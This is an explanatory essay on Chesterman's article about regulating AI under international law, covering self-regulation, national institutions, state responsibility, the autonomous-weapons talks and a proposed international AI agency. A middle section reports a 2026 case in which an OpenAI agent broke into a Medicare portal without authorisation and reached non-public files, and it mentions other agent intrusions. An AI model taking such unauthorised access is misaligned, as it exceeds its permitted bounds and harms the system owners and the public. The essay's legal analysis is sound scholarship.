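# Simon Chesterman's "Weapons of Mass Disruption": artificial intelligence and international law

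## The article and its three levels of regulation

*"Weapons of Mass Disruption": Artificial Intelligence and International Law* (2021) is an article by the legal scholar Simon Chesterman about which institutions could regulate artificial intelligence (AI) that causes harm across borders. He proposes three levels of regulation. Industry bodies should write technical standards, national governments should make and enforce most of the law, and a new international agency should uphold a few worldwide prohibitions, which he calls "red lines". He models that agency on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which states set up in 1957 to promote peaceful nuclear energy and to check that nobody diverts it to weapons.

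In 2021 Chesterman was dean of law at the National University of Singapore and senior director of AI governance at AI Singapore, the national AI programme. His background was in international law, and his earlier books covered humanitarian intervention, United Nations administration of war-torn territories and the oversight of intelligence agencies.

Chesterman first presented the paper at an online conference in March 2021. The editors of the *Cambridge International Law Journal* (2020) had chosen national sovereignty and international co-operation as the conference theme, with the Covid-19 pandemic in mind. A working paper dated 23 April 2021 followed, and then the journal version (volume 10, pages 181–203). Quotations below are from the working paper. The two texts are probably close, because the abstract in the law blog post *AI Regulation* (2023), which gives the journal citation, matches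 the working paper's word for word, including a missing "by" in the first line.

Both versions draw heavily on Chesterman's book *We, the Robots?* (2021). Its eighth chapter, *New Institutions*, has the same headings in the same order and a nearly identical summary. Some of the article's larger claims rest on arguments that he makes only in the book. The article is a short survey and covers autonomous weapons, cybercrime and human rights only briefly.

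### The problem and the legal vocabulary

In the book, Chesterman names three properties that make AI systems hard to regulate. The first is speed. Computers can do lawful things, such as trading shares or matching a competitor's prices, so fast that rules written for human traders stop working. The second is autonomy. A system may act with no person at the controls, but driving law, for example, assumes a driver. The third is opacity, because sometimes a company keeps a system's workings secret or nobody can explain them in terms a person could follow. The article adds that a harmful system may not stay in the country where it was built and may be impossible to link to any jurisdiction, which makes it unclear who can regulate it.

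Chesterman uses "regulation" to mean public control of an activity by a body connected, however loosely, to the state. That control can work through binding rules, supervised self-regulation or incentives such as taxes. He wants to prevent activities from escaping every government's control merely because a machine now carries them out.

International law supplies some of the means, and three of its terms recur. A treaty is a written agreement that binds the states that have consented to it. Customary international law, or custom, is unwritten and arises from general state practice that states accept as law. State responsibility is the set of rules on when a state is legally answerable for a breach of international law and what the consequences are. Boutin, in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, describes state responsibility as relatively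 underexplored for AI. Chesterman also uses "State Responsibility" as the heading for his discussion of legislatures, governments and courts, where it means only the tasks that fall to national authorities.

International law binds mainly states. It mostly affects companies and individual programmers indirectly, through what governments do to comply with it. National regulation therefore matters even to a reader interested only in the global level.

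### Why nuclear power

Chesterman opens with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built under the stands of a Chicago football field. It ran for four minutes and generated less than a watt. Two and a half years later the same wartime programme had produced the bombs that destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. He gives three reasons why this history is relevant to AI.

Nuclear technology had enormous potential for good and ill, and people have mostly used it well, in power generation, medicine and agriculture. No state has used nuclear weapons in conflict since 1945, and only a handful have them, which would have surprised observers in the early Cold War.

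There is also an existing institution to copy, the IAEA. In 1946 the United States, Britain and Canada proposed giving an international body exclusive control of atomic power, from the ownership of raw materials to the running of power plants, but the Soviet Union refused. In his 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, President Eisenhower proposed nearly the reverse. Nuclear materials and expertise would be spread widely, and states would be asked in exchange to renounce the bomb. The IAEA grew out of that proposal.

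Chesterman's remaining reason is that scientists raised the alarm in both nuclear physics and AI. Fermi and his colleagues saw the dangers of their own work early, and AI researchers have been the most vocal in calling for international regulation. Scientists drove most of the guides and principles on AI, and states tended to follow.

The reasons are not equally strong. Restraint since 1945 shows that states can hold back from a dangerous technology, but it does not show how much the IAEA contributed, and Chesterman himself attributes the small number of nuclear states to their own decisions as well as to the system of verification. The point about scientists also gives only partial support, because he takes from the nuclear case that good norms are "necessary but not sufficient", which is a reason to doubt that the AI community's many declarations will achieve much unaided. The case depends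 mainly on the argument that a model is already available, and that argument holds only if AI resembles nuclear material closely enough for the IAEA's methods to transfer.

### Industry standards

Chesterman starts from the demand for regulation rather than from a list of possible regulators, and asks what each kind of risk needs. Most risks need managing, and for those he would rely heavily on standards that industry develops, because best practices and technical protocols change faster than legislatures can write laws.

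Technology companies had not always wanted regulation. Bill Gates used to boast that Microsoft had no office in Washington. Chesterman thinks attitudes changed in the 2010s because experts began to warn of catastrophic harm, the Cambridge Analytica scandal over harvested Facebook data destroyed consumer trust, and companies expected government action. He notes that Microsoft, IBM and Google all published AI principles in early 2018. The scandal explains only part of this, because the whistle-blower went on the record in March 2018, before IBM and Google published but two months after Microsoft did. Anonymous reports had circulated earlier, but the European Union's coming data protection law looks like the better explanation for Microsoft.

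Standards give people a shared vocabulary. When a carmaker and a regulator discuss an "autonomous" vehicle, both can refer to the levels of automation that the Society of Automotive Engineers defined. Standards can also spread good practice, as the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers hoped to do with its principles for ethically aligned design. Private bodies can even run important infrastructure. ICANN, a non-profit corporation in California, has administered the internet's system of names and addresses since 1998, which keeps one state from controlling the work too closely and keeps it from stalling among many states.

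Standards also matter in court. When someone sues a company for negligence, the judge has to decide whether it took reasonable care, and there may be few earlier cases involving a new technology. An industry standard helps to establish what was reasonable, so even a voluntary standard can gain some legal force without legislation.

The standard example of scientists regulating themselves is the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA, the technique of joining DNA from different sources in one molecule. Guttinger (2018), in *Trust in Science*, writes that researchers were worried because they could not predict how the new combinations would behave, and because some experiments would involve bacterial toxins or sequences from cancer-causing viruses. Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, recount that a group under the biochemist Paul Berg called for a moratorium in 1974, and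 that some 140 people, mostly molecular biologists, met in California the following February to decide how to lift it. They agreed that researchers should build containment into the design of each experiment, match it to the estimated risk, and postpone experiments where they could not guarantee containment. The US National Institutes of Health turned the principles into funding guidelines in 1976.

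Chesterman doubts that anyone could repeat this for AI. Nearly all the biologists worked at public institutions, they trusted one another to respect the moratorium, and most of the leading ones could fit into one meeting. AI research is scattered and competitive. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, held its own meeting at Asilomar in 2017, but the resulting AI principles became one set among dozens, "noticed, to be sure, but hardly authoritative".

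Chesterman slightly overstates the contrast between the two eras. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, shows that commercial interests were already involved in 1975. Stanford University had filed for a patent on the basic techniques the previous November, and Berg, who helped to organise the conference, knew of the effort. One of the inventors founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. In the race to clone the insulin gene, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco breached the rules that came out of Asilomar. This weakens Chesterman's description of the biologists but supports his conclusion, since competition undermined self-regulation even in its most celebrated case.

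According to Blue and Hogan, participants at an Asilomar reunion twenty-five years later, including many of the original organisers, agreed that the model no longer suited the field, partly because commercial conflicts of interest had undermined it. The fiftieth-anniversary meeting in 2025 produced no joint statement, as Bossu (2025) reported in *The Asilomar 2025 conference, a pipe dream*. Participants instead issued separate appeals, each of which needed endorsement by 10% of attendees to be accepted, according to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*.

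Chesterman expects self-regulation of AI to fail in one of two ways. The field may split into a part that follows the rules and a part that ignores them, as the internet has its dark web. Or companies may treat ethics as public relations, and here he cites Google's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council. Walker's *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019) announced the council's eight members on 26 March 2019 and promised four meetings that year and a published report. By 4 April Google had added a note to the announcement saying that it was ending the council because it could not work as intended "in the current environment". Reuters' *Google to pull plug on AI ethics council* (2019) reported a controversy over two of the members.

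This is weak evidence of marketing, because the council hardly existed long enough for anyone to see what it would have done. It is better evidence that an adviser created by a company depends on that company, which can abolish it in nine days without any outsider having a say.

Even universally accepted standards would not remove the risk of regulatory capture, in which the people overseeing an industry come to identify with it and lose their independence. Chesterman points out that this also happens to government officials and judges. He proposes protecting regulators' independence, making it harder to restrict the flow of information, and regulating at more than one level so that no single captured body decides everything.

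Blue and Hogan raise a different objection, which would hold even if self-regulation worked. They argue that the Asilomar model lets the people who build a technology, and stand to profit from it, define what counts as a risk, while the public waits to hear what they decide. Chesterman says less about this in the article, but his position in *We, the Robots?* is compatible with it. He holds there that companies will continue to shape standards, and that those standards will be most legitimate when publicly accountable institutions endorse them.

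### What national governments can do

Those institutions belong mainly to states. Chesterman maintains that existing national institutions and norms can regulate most applications of AI. He refers readers to the book for this claim and briefly discusses the three branches of government.

Legislatures have democratic legitimacy, and their laws apply to everyone. They are suited to decisions about contested values and to cases where people agree on the need for clear rules with strong enforcement. They are also slow, and their mistakes are hard to undo. Chesterman allows that states may prefer "masterly inactivity" until there is agreement. His book cites a 2018 review of Singapore's penal code, which observed that no country had specific rules on criminal liability for AI and warned that going first might put off leading companies. Waiting has drawbacks too, and Chesterman mentions Facebook,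 which made money from users' personal data while data protection law was at an early stage.

Executive agencies can move faster. A product safety regulator or a data protection authority can publish guidance and talk to developers before anything goes wrong, and it has wide discretion where a statute is vague. But agencies struggle to match the private sector's expertise, and the further they are from elected politicians, the harder they are to hold to account. They may regulate too much or too little. If they do nothing, companies may avoid worthwhile risks or pass them on to consumers.

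Courts adapt the law to new facts as disputes arise, but they depend on the cases that people bring, and in most countries they cannot rule on hypothetical ones. An appeal can take years, and the technology may be obsolete by then. Chesterman cites the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who warned that great cases exert "a kind of hydraulic pressure" that bends settled principles. Chesterman asks whether AI will exert similar pressure, and answers that courts have mostly coped.

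That answer holds only if someone can attribute the AI system's conduct to a person or company that the law recognises, and the claimant can prove the case. Opaque systems make proof difficult, and if a system has no identifiable owner, there is nobody to sue. National courts can probably handle the ordinary case of a faulty product from a known manufacturer, but the cases that prompted the article are the least likely to meet Chesterman's conditions.

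### The AI Ombudsperson

Chesterman proposes a new national official, the AI Ombudsperson, for harms that none of these institutions covers. The office of ombudsperson originated in Scandinavia. The state appoints someone to represent the public's interests, usually by investigating complaints and recommending remedies. The International Ombudsman Institute has member institutions in more than 120 countries, so the only new element is devoting one to AI.

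The office would have to be independent of both government and industry. Its broad mandate would cover harms and injustice from AI that existing norms and institutions cannot prevent or resolve. It could open inquiries on its own initiative, which may be the most valuable part of the proposal. A complaints system or a right to an explanation helps only people who know that something has harmed them, and a person whom an algorithm has passed over for a loan or a job may never find out.

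Chesterman wants the ombudsperson to have more powers than the traditional office had. The ombudsperson should be able to compel cooperation and obtain documents, including privileged ones. Proceedings could be confidential, but there must be an option to publish the outcome. The ombudsperson could recommend changes in practice, policy or legislation. These recommendations would not be binding, though best practice is to require the legislature or other recipient to give reasons for rejecting them.

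Chesterman expects much of the ombudsperson's work to be referring people to the right agency or court. Existing ombudspersons could take on the role, and the European Union's data protection authorities already do parts of it. He prefers a dedicated office, alone or within a larger body, because the subject takes so long to learn. But he also says that public agencies struggle to keep up with private expertise, and a small new office would be hiring from the same pool. He says that resources, among other things, matter more than the official's title, but he discusses only independence, mandate and powers.

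### Why a global level is needed

An ombudsperson with every power on this list would still work for only one state, and laws in one jurisdiction may go unenforced in another. If a dangerous system with global reach can operate from wherever the rules are loosest, strict regulation elsewhere gives limited protection. Chesterman writes that regulation based on "the sovereignty of territorially-bound states is not fit for purpose" in an interconnected world.

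The other reason is that Chesterman thinks some risks call for prohibition rather than management. His leading candidates for prohibition are weaponised AI and AI that nobody can contain. Industry self-restraint will not preserve such prohibitions, because anyone who defects may gain an advantage over those who comply, and a national ban leaves the activity lawful in other countries. Existing international law addresses part of the problem but leaves gaps, so he turns to the hypothetical International Artificial Intelligence Agency (IAIA).

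Chesterman considers comprehensive global regulation of AI "unrealistic and probably undesirable", and would confine the global level to activities that violate fundamental norms or pose significant threats across borders. Even this limited plan needs the consent of the states that would give up the most. In the preface to the book, he observes that China and the United States, the leaders in AI, are among the states most wary of international constraint, and that the states best placed to establish global norms therefore have the least interest in doing so.

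## What existing treaties and custom can and cannot do

International law already places some duties on states regarding AI, without any new treaty or agency. Chesterman thinks that law will be ineffective unless states agree on the rules, someone can attribute conduct to a state or another actor, and breaches have adequate consequences. He has low expectations because states are formally equal and usually seek consensus, so negotiations can take decades and tend to produce only what the most reluctant party will accept. Negotiations have gone best when states shared a narrow goal. For example, states protected the ozone layer from one family of chemicals but have had far more trouble with climate change.

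### Which rules apply

By default, a state may do anything international law does not forbid. Lawyers call this the *Lotus* principle, after a French steamer that collided with a Turkish ship on the high seas in 1926, killing eight people. Turkey prosecuted the French officer on watch, and France argued that Turkey needed a rule permitting the prosecution. In 1927 the Permanent Court of International Justice held that France had to identify a rule against the prosecution, and the court found no such rule. A state that builds a dangerous AI system, or lets a company build one, can likewise argue that no rule forbids it. Chesterman writes that states must have "specifically consented" to a prohibition. That is true of treaties but too strong for custom, which can bind a state that stayed silent while the custom was forming.

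Chesterman says only that the law on lethal autonomous weapon systems, which select and attack targets without further human intervention, comes largely from treaties. The main ones are the Geneva Conventions of 1949 and their First Additional Protocol of 1977, which govern warfare generally, and the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The CCW is a framework to which states have added protocols on particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. None of these protocols deals with autonomous weapons. An army that uses autonomous weapons must obey the ordinary laws of war, but no treaty specifically forbids possessing them.

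Treaties also prohibit discrimination, which can occur when software that filters job applications has learned from biased records. A state that joins a human rights treaty may have to ensure the rights in it as well as respect them, and Chesterman notes that this sometimes requires legislation. Coco and Dias (2024), in *‘Handle with Care’*, explain that the state must also protect people against foreseeable violations by others, including companies and foreign governments. They argue that a government cannot use an AI system's unpredictability as an excuse, because that unpredictability is common knowledge. But the duty covers people within the state's jurisdiction and only arguably extends abroad, so it helps least with the cross-border harm that concerns Chesterman.

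Custom addresses harm across borders. In *Corfu Channel* (1949), the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible after mines in its waters damaged two British warships and killed more than forty sailors. Nobody proved who had laid the mines, but the court found that Albania must have known about them and gave no warning. A state may not knowingly let anyone use its territory to violate the rights of other states. In its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the court confirmed that states must ensure that activities under their jurisdiction and control respect the environment of other states and of areas beyond national control. Chesterman cites the opinion for a broader duty covering harm to other states in general.

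The standard is mostly due diligence, or reasonable care. Chesterman says how much care is reasonable depends on the nature of the activity, the scientific knowledge of the time and the state's capabilities. *Pulp Mills* (2010), a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over factories on a shared river, illustrates how much leeway this gives states. The court found that Uruguay had failed to inform the river's joint commission, as their treaty required, but did not find that it had breached its duty to prevent pollution.

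States have accepted a stricter standard for space. Under the 1972 Space Liability Convention, a launching state is "absolutely liable" for damage that its space object causes on the Earth's surface, however careful the state was. When a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite broke up over northern Canada in 1978, Canada relied on the convention, and the Soviet Union eventually agreed to pay three million Canadian dollars. Chesterman calls the convention an interesting model. It would be hard to extend to AI, because space launches are few, conspicuous and traceable to a launching state, whereas anyone can run an AI system on rented computers.

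Chesterman finds that without a treaty, states have only two obligations. They must take reasonable care to prevent transboundary harm from AI, and they must notify the affected states if harm occurs. A state that has taken such care is not responsible for accidents or for malicious acts by rogue actors. He accepts that notification may not be enough to avert a catastrophe.

Coco and Dias demand more of states than Chesterman does, because they separate two rules that he treats as one. The *Corfu Channel* rule applies when a state knew, or should have known, of acts on its territory that violate another state's rights. The no-harm rule applies to significant harm, even from lawful activity, and a mere risk can trigger it. The worse the possible harm, the more care the state must take, even if the probability is low. On their account, the state of origin must also provide redress, and it breaches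 the no-harm rule if it fails to compensate the victim when harm occurs. The state would then have a duty to compensate as well as Chesterman's duty to notify.

Coco and Dias's version is also easier to contest. The International Law Commission (ILC), the UN's expert body for codifying international law, limited its draft articles on prevention to physical uses of territory with physical effects across a border. Coco and Dias reply that custom extends beyond this limit, citing state practice on lost revenue, anxiety about nuclear damage and the cost of relocating people. Those precedents are not closely analogous to disinformation or stolen data. Chesterman's account is probably the safer statement of what a state must do, but he does not mention the physical limit, which could exclude much of the harm that AI systems cause.

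### When a state answers for an AI system

All these duties fall on states, so an AI system's conduct, or the failure to prevent it, has to be linked to a state. The rules for doing this are in the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, which took half a century to write. Chesterman thinks the commission could finish only because it set aside the question of what counts as a wrong and kept to more technical, less political questions. The articles are not a treaty, but he treats them as reflecting custom.

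Article 5 covers persons or entities that are not state organs but that the state's law empowers to exercise governmental authority. Under article 7, the state remains responsible when they exceed that authority or contravene instructions, as long as they act in their official capacity. Chesterman concludes that a state is responsible for AI systems used by its agencies and subcontractors, even when a system goes beyond its intended protocols. For example, if a border agency's screening software starts rejecting travellers on grounds that nobody authorised, the government cannot avoid responsibility by calling it a malfunction.

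Article 8 makes a state responsible for people who act on its instructions or under its direction or control. Chesterman notes that it is unclear how much control is required, and he thinks the article fits truly autonomous systems less well.

Chesterman is probably right about government systems, but article 5 is an odd basis for his conclusion. He relies on the ILC's commentary, which does not limit "entity" to legal persons. But the commentary's examples, such as office holders, departments and companies, are all people or bodies made up of people, and it is hard to see how a state's law would "empower" software. Article 4, which Chesterman does not discuss, is a simpler basis. It makes the conduct of any state organ the conduct of the state, and a ministry that runs an AI system is an organ using a tool. Coco and Dias also treat AI as a technology that states use, though they do not discuss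 article 5 in this connection. The choice of article would matter only if AI systems began to exercise public powers with no official involved.

An act can be attributed to a state without breaching international law. In *Two nodes of interaction* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Tsvetelina van Benthem imagines a state's defensive AI system that interferes with another state's sovereignty without the knowledge of the people who deployed it. The operation would probably count as the deploying state's act, but van Benthem asks whether breaching the duty to respect sovereignty requires intent. If it does, the state might escape responsibility because no human meant to intrude.

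The ILC's articles do not directly cover the acts of private individuals and companies. A state that neither directed a company nor gave it public powers is responsible only for its own failure to take care. Companies develop most advanced AI, so Chesterman's account has to rely mainly on this duty of due diligence.

In cyber operations, attribution also means finding out who did something, which is difficult because attackers can hide by working through other people's machines in several countries. Chesterman regards this as a practical problem rather than a normative one. The rules exist, but it can be hard to tell whom to apply them to. AI could make this worse because a system may keep operating after its owner has lost track of it.

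An injured state needs to know which government failed to take care, and that government needs somebody to regulate. Chesterman therefore suggests, as a possible red line, a worldwide requirement that the conduct of AI systems remain traceable to "an entity with a presence in at least one state". Britain won *Corfu Channel* without proving who had laid the mines, but it knew they were in Albanian waters. An AI system running on servers in several countries may have no comparable location.

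### Weak enforcement

Chesterman considers enforcement the biggest hurdle. A state that breaches international law must stop and make reparation, but often no court has jurisdiction over it and no police force can compel it. International law operates between notional equals, without the sovereign who stands above the subjects of domestic law. Chesterman dismisses the old argument that it is therefore not really law. He calls its weakness "a feature, not a bug", because fewer states would adhere to stricter laws or join stronger institutions.

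This explains well enough why states join weak regimes, but it is a poor defence of such regimes when the aim is a prohibition. A safety standard that most countries follow does some good even if a few ignore it, whereas a ban on a weapon that gives its owner an advantage is worth much less if the few states able to build the weapon do not join.

### An example: the Medicare breach of 2026

On 18 June 2026 an AI agent belonging to the American company OpenAI got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) gives a timeline based on press reports and OpenAI's own account. The agent had no private account or password, but it made the server run instructions that it sent through a public reporting interface. OpenAI discovered this in mid-August. On 10 September it emailed a public inbox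 at the government agency Services Australia, where staff read the message the next day. They told Australia's signals intelligence agency on 15 September and first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) also reported delays in Canberra.

Coker (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that the agent accessed both public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026).

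Chesterman wrote five years before the breach, so this application of his account is not his own. The intrusion was almost certainly not an act of the United States. OpenAI is a private company, and nothing in these reports suggests that American law had given it public powers for this work or that the government was directing it. The agent's acting without instructions does not change this, because article 7 applies only to those already exercising a state's authority. The answer would change if an American intelligence agency had been running the same agent.

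Australia could still argue that the United States had failed to take reasonable care. Under the *Corfu Channel* rule, it would have to show that American authorities knew, or should have known, that the company's agents might break into foreign systems. The timing makes this harder to show. The widely reported incident in which OpenAI agents compromised Hugging Face, a developer of computational tools, happened in July, and the news that other OpenAI agents had hijacked a German website in the spring came out even later, as EJIL: Talk! recounts. The United States would find a similar breach much harder to excuse now. Australia could instead invoke the no-harm rule, under which the existence of a risk may be enough, but it would then have to show significant harm, and access to a statistics portal probably falls short. Under a rule modelled on the Space Liability Convention, Australia would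 have to prove damage but not a lack of care.

The duty to notify is poorly suited to this case. Australia heard nothing for 84 days, and *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (Kobie, 2026) reports Anthony Albanese's complaint about the delay. But the duty falls on states, so OpenAI owed Australia nothing under it, and a state cannot give notice of something it does not know about. The delay would put the United States in breach of its obligations only if its government had known and kept quiet, or if reasonable care already includes making companies report such incidents. Albanese raised the incident in a speech at the United Nations and told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed, according to Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*. Those are political responses, and on this analysis international law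 offered little more.

OpenAI's agent would also have satisfied Chesterman's traceability requirement, at least formally, because it had an identifiable owner in a known country. But traceability does little to help a victim that has not detected the intrusion, and Australia learned of this one from the owner, nearly three months late.

### The laws of war

The Medicare breach caused no reported physical damage. When AI does cause such damage, especially in armed conflict, far more law applies than Chesterman describes. He does not set out the rules on targeting, the duty to review new weapons, or the test for when a cyber operation counts as a use of force.

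Coco and Dias explain that the targeting rules require attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, to choose methods that limit harm to civilians, and to call off an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military. Calling off an attack is difficult if a machine picks the target and its operator has no time to override it. Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol also requires states to check whether a new weapon would be unlawful in its normal or expected use. This check is harder for systems that keep learning, and Coco and Dias argue that a weapon without human control would probably fail a diligent review. But each state reviews the weapons it wants to acquire and decides how to carry out those reviews.

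The UN Charter forbids states from using force against one another, but it was drafted long before cyber operations existed. The *Tallinn Manual*, an influential but non-binding guide to the law on cyber operations, treats an operation as a use of force if its scale and effects are comparable to those of a conventional use of force. The Medicare breach would fall far below that threshold.

Scholars disagree about whether the existing law of war is enough to govern autonomous weapons. Valentin Jeutner argues that it already regulates them comprehensively, but leaves open whether states need stricter rules, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Jeutner on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons* (2026). In an article summarised in Asser Institute's *AI Is killing autonomously. Time for new rules* (2026), León Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that there is a gap in accountability because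 humanitarian and criminal law rely heavily on human decisions and intent, and in some attacks no human chose the target. One of his examples is a swarm of ten drones that killed at least two combatants near Bakhmut in Ukraine. He wants enforceable duties for states that deploy unpredictable weapons and liability for the companies that develop them.

The law may cover every use of a weapon even if nobody can be convicted for a particular death. State responsibility, which Chesterman emphasises, helps here because an injured state does not usually have to prove that a particular soldier committed a crime.

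### Treaty talks on autonomous weapons

States have discussed autonomous weapons within the CCW for more than ten years. From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts had instructions to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" (CCW, 2025). Even describing the weapons took a long time. In GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the experts provisionally agreed to describe them as a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. The experts adopted their final report on 4 September 2026, according to their chair's statement in a UN transcript (UN, 2026).

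Support for going further looked broad. Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that 163 countries voted for a related resolution on 29 October. By then, the Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer had proposed that states complete a draft protocol by 2028. According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported negotiating a binding instrument or were open to it.

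The CCW's review conference nevertheless ended in Geneva on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The CCW works by consensus, so one state can block a decision. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that the majority kept weakening the text through the last night to win the support of both Russia and the United States. They changed a protocol to an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning the draft still contained the word "negotiate" and a reference to prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both, and by half past three they were gone. The final wording was "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

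The experts will work on that instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only afterwards whether to make it binding. The United States had favoured voluntary norms, Jurist reported, and Russia contended that existing humanitarian law already governs the technology. The Swiss president of the conference defended the result as a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross disagreed and regretted the lack of "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" (ICRC, 2026). The Swiss view has some merit, since the experts' task has grown from elements of an instrument to a whole instrument, but this is little progress for a decade of talks.

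Chesterman's point about adherents explains the majority's concessions, but the weaker wording did not even secure a commitment to negotiate binding rules. Løvold concludes that states serious about regulating these weapons will have to do it outside the CCW. States banned anti-personnel landmines that way in 1997, after CCW talks had produced only restrictions. The United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty, and a ban on autonomous weapons made the same way would probably start without them too.

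## The proposed International Artificial Intelligence Agency

Even a treaty that every major power joined would need someone to check compliance. Chesterman gives that job to the hypothetical IAIA, which he sketches in a few pages after rejecting several bodies that already existed or would have been easier to create.

### The rejected alternatives

When Chesterman wrote, the most common proposal was a body that included governments, companies and technical experts. The lawyer Jacob Turner had suggested modeling it on ICANN, which runs the internet's naming system. Chesterman sees the appeal, since AI and internet governance share subject matter and personnel, but ICANN only coordinates domain names and resolves disputes about them. Hardly anyone gains by breaking away from a shared naming system, but a state may gain a great deal by secretly building a forbidden weapon.

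In December 2018 Canada and France announced an International Panel on AI, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for governments. It became the Global Partnership on AI, with a secretariat in Paris at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies. Chesterman suspects that the OECD link and the emphasis on human rights reflected a desire to exclude China. The United States at first refused to join because it feared the effect on business, then changed its mind, citing the need to check China's approach to AI. Chesterman calls the partnership's goals worthy but thinks it makes a split into rival approaches more likely.

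The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency that began in 1865 as the International Telegraph Union, includes China. Chesterman thinks the ITU or the UN could host talks on norms. If states gave the ITU an operational role, he expects it would cause the same alarm as an earlier proposal for it to take over from ICANN, when critics feared for the free flow of information online.

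Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, prefer much of what Chesterman rejected. They recommend an agency inspired by the IPCC, and suggest that the ITU could take on the work because it already combines standards with regulations that states revise regularly. The disagreement is mostly about what the agency is for. Chesterman's objections are much weaker if AI needs only a scientific panel to gather evidence and a standards body to write rules, but they matter if somebody has to verify that states are keeping to a ban.

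### The bargain

The IAEA offered states peaceful nuclear technology if they renounced the bomb, which also assured the nuclear powers that they would keep their military advantage for the time being. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 formalised this two-tier system and put the IAEA in charge of checking the states without nuclear weapons. The nuclear powers promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, but Chesterman notes that even the IAEA's own history describes the agency as "essentially irrelevant" to the Cold War arms race. The peaceful benefits also fell short, as electricity never became "too cheap to meter" and the agency achieved more in medicine and agriculture than in power generation.

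Chesterman imagines a deal on AI between the most advanced states, such as the United States and China, and everyone else. The leaders in autonomous weapons may come to see that a world full of such weapons would be deeply unstable, and they cannot expect to keep the technology to themselves. The other states have shorter-term needs, and Chesterman points to the "AI for Good" conferences that the ITU has held since 2017. He thinks the name echoes Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace".

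Chesterman does not say what the other states would receive. It could be chips, computing time, finished models or training for their engineers, and the leading states would give up far more by providing some of these than others. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes that only states whose regulation of the most advanced AI had passed an international agency's checks could import state-of-the-art chips. Chips suit this kind of bargain because they are scarce and exporters can withhold them, though withholding them would matter less to a country that can make its own.

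A bigger difficulty with the bargain, which Chesterman does not address directly, is that the leading states would be harder to persuade than the nuclear powers were. The nuclear powers kept their bombs, but he wants a ban on autonomous weapons that applies reciprocally, so the leading states would have to give up these weapons too. The better precedent may be the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which polices a ban that applies equally to all its members. States modelled it on the IAEA, according to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024).

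If the leading states insisted on keeping some AI systems for themselves, the agency would have to accept open privilege. Chesterman calls this one of the trickiest parts of building international institutions, and describes nuclear status and the Security Council veto as the most blatant concessions to military might. He suggests smallpox as an analogy. After the world eradicated the disease, the United States and Russia kept small stocks of the virus, officially because they had the most secure laboratories and unofficially because of Cold War politics. But a state licensed to run AI systems that others had renounced could profit from them every day, while a frozen virus is of little everyday use.

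Chesterman admits that conditions for creating an international agency may be worse than in the 1950s, because many people now question the legitimacy of global institutions. Even then, the Soviet Union took time to accept Eisenhower's plan, and Senator Joseph McCarthy (the working paper calls him Douglas) denounced it as "insane".

### The two red lines on weaponisation

Chesterman wants the agency to have a clear and limited agenda, with enforcement that escalates in steps. Its main red line would be the weaponisation of AI, which he defines both narrowly and broadly. The narrow version would prohibit developing lethal autonomous weapon systems that lack "meaningful human control", a disputed standard for how much a human must direct a weapon's use of force. The broad version would prohibit developing AI systems that pose a real risk of being uncontrollable or uncontainable.

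Chesterman points out that states have already given up weapons that might have helped them win, such as chemical and biological weapons and blinding lasers. Armies accept limits on their methods because they know the same limits bind their opponents, so he sees "no reason" why a reciprocal ban on autonomous weapons should be unattainable. This is too confident. The major powers could renounce blinding lasers without much changing their ability to fight, but autonomous weapons look far more useful. Five years after the paper was published, states had still not agreed even to negotiate a binding treaty.

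Reciprocity also depends on verification, and compliance with the narrow line is hard to verify. An inspector who takes a drone apart cannot tell from the hardware whether a person must approve each strike. Even if the software requires approval during the inspection, an update can remove that requirement the next day.

Chesterman considers the broad line more debatable and asks less of states under it. They would agree on the principle that AI must remain under human control, then periodically review progress towards general AI and reconsider whether research needs limits. Although he lists this among the prohibitions, it would at first commit states only to further discussion. That is probably as much as they would have accepted in 2021. But the proposal leaves open who decides that a risk has become "real", and what happens to a company's research while reviewers debate the question.

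### Standards and traceability

Writing safety standards was at first an incidental task for the IAEA. Its standards do not bind states, but states rely on them when they draft their own nuclear laws. The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 exposed serious gaps, and states then turned some of the non-binding rules into treaties. Chesterman thinks the IAIA could develop in the same way, giving priority to human control and transparency.

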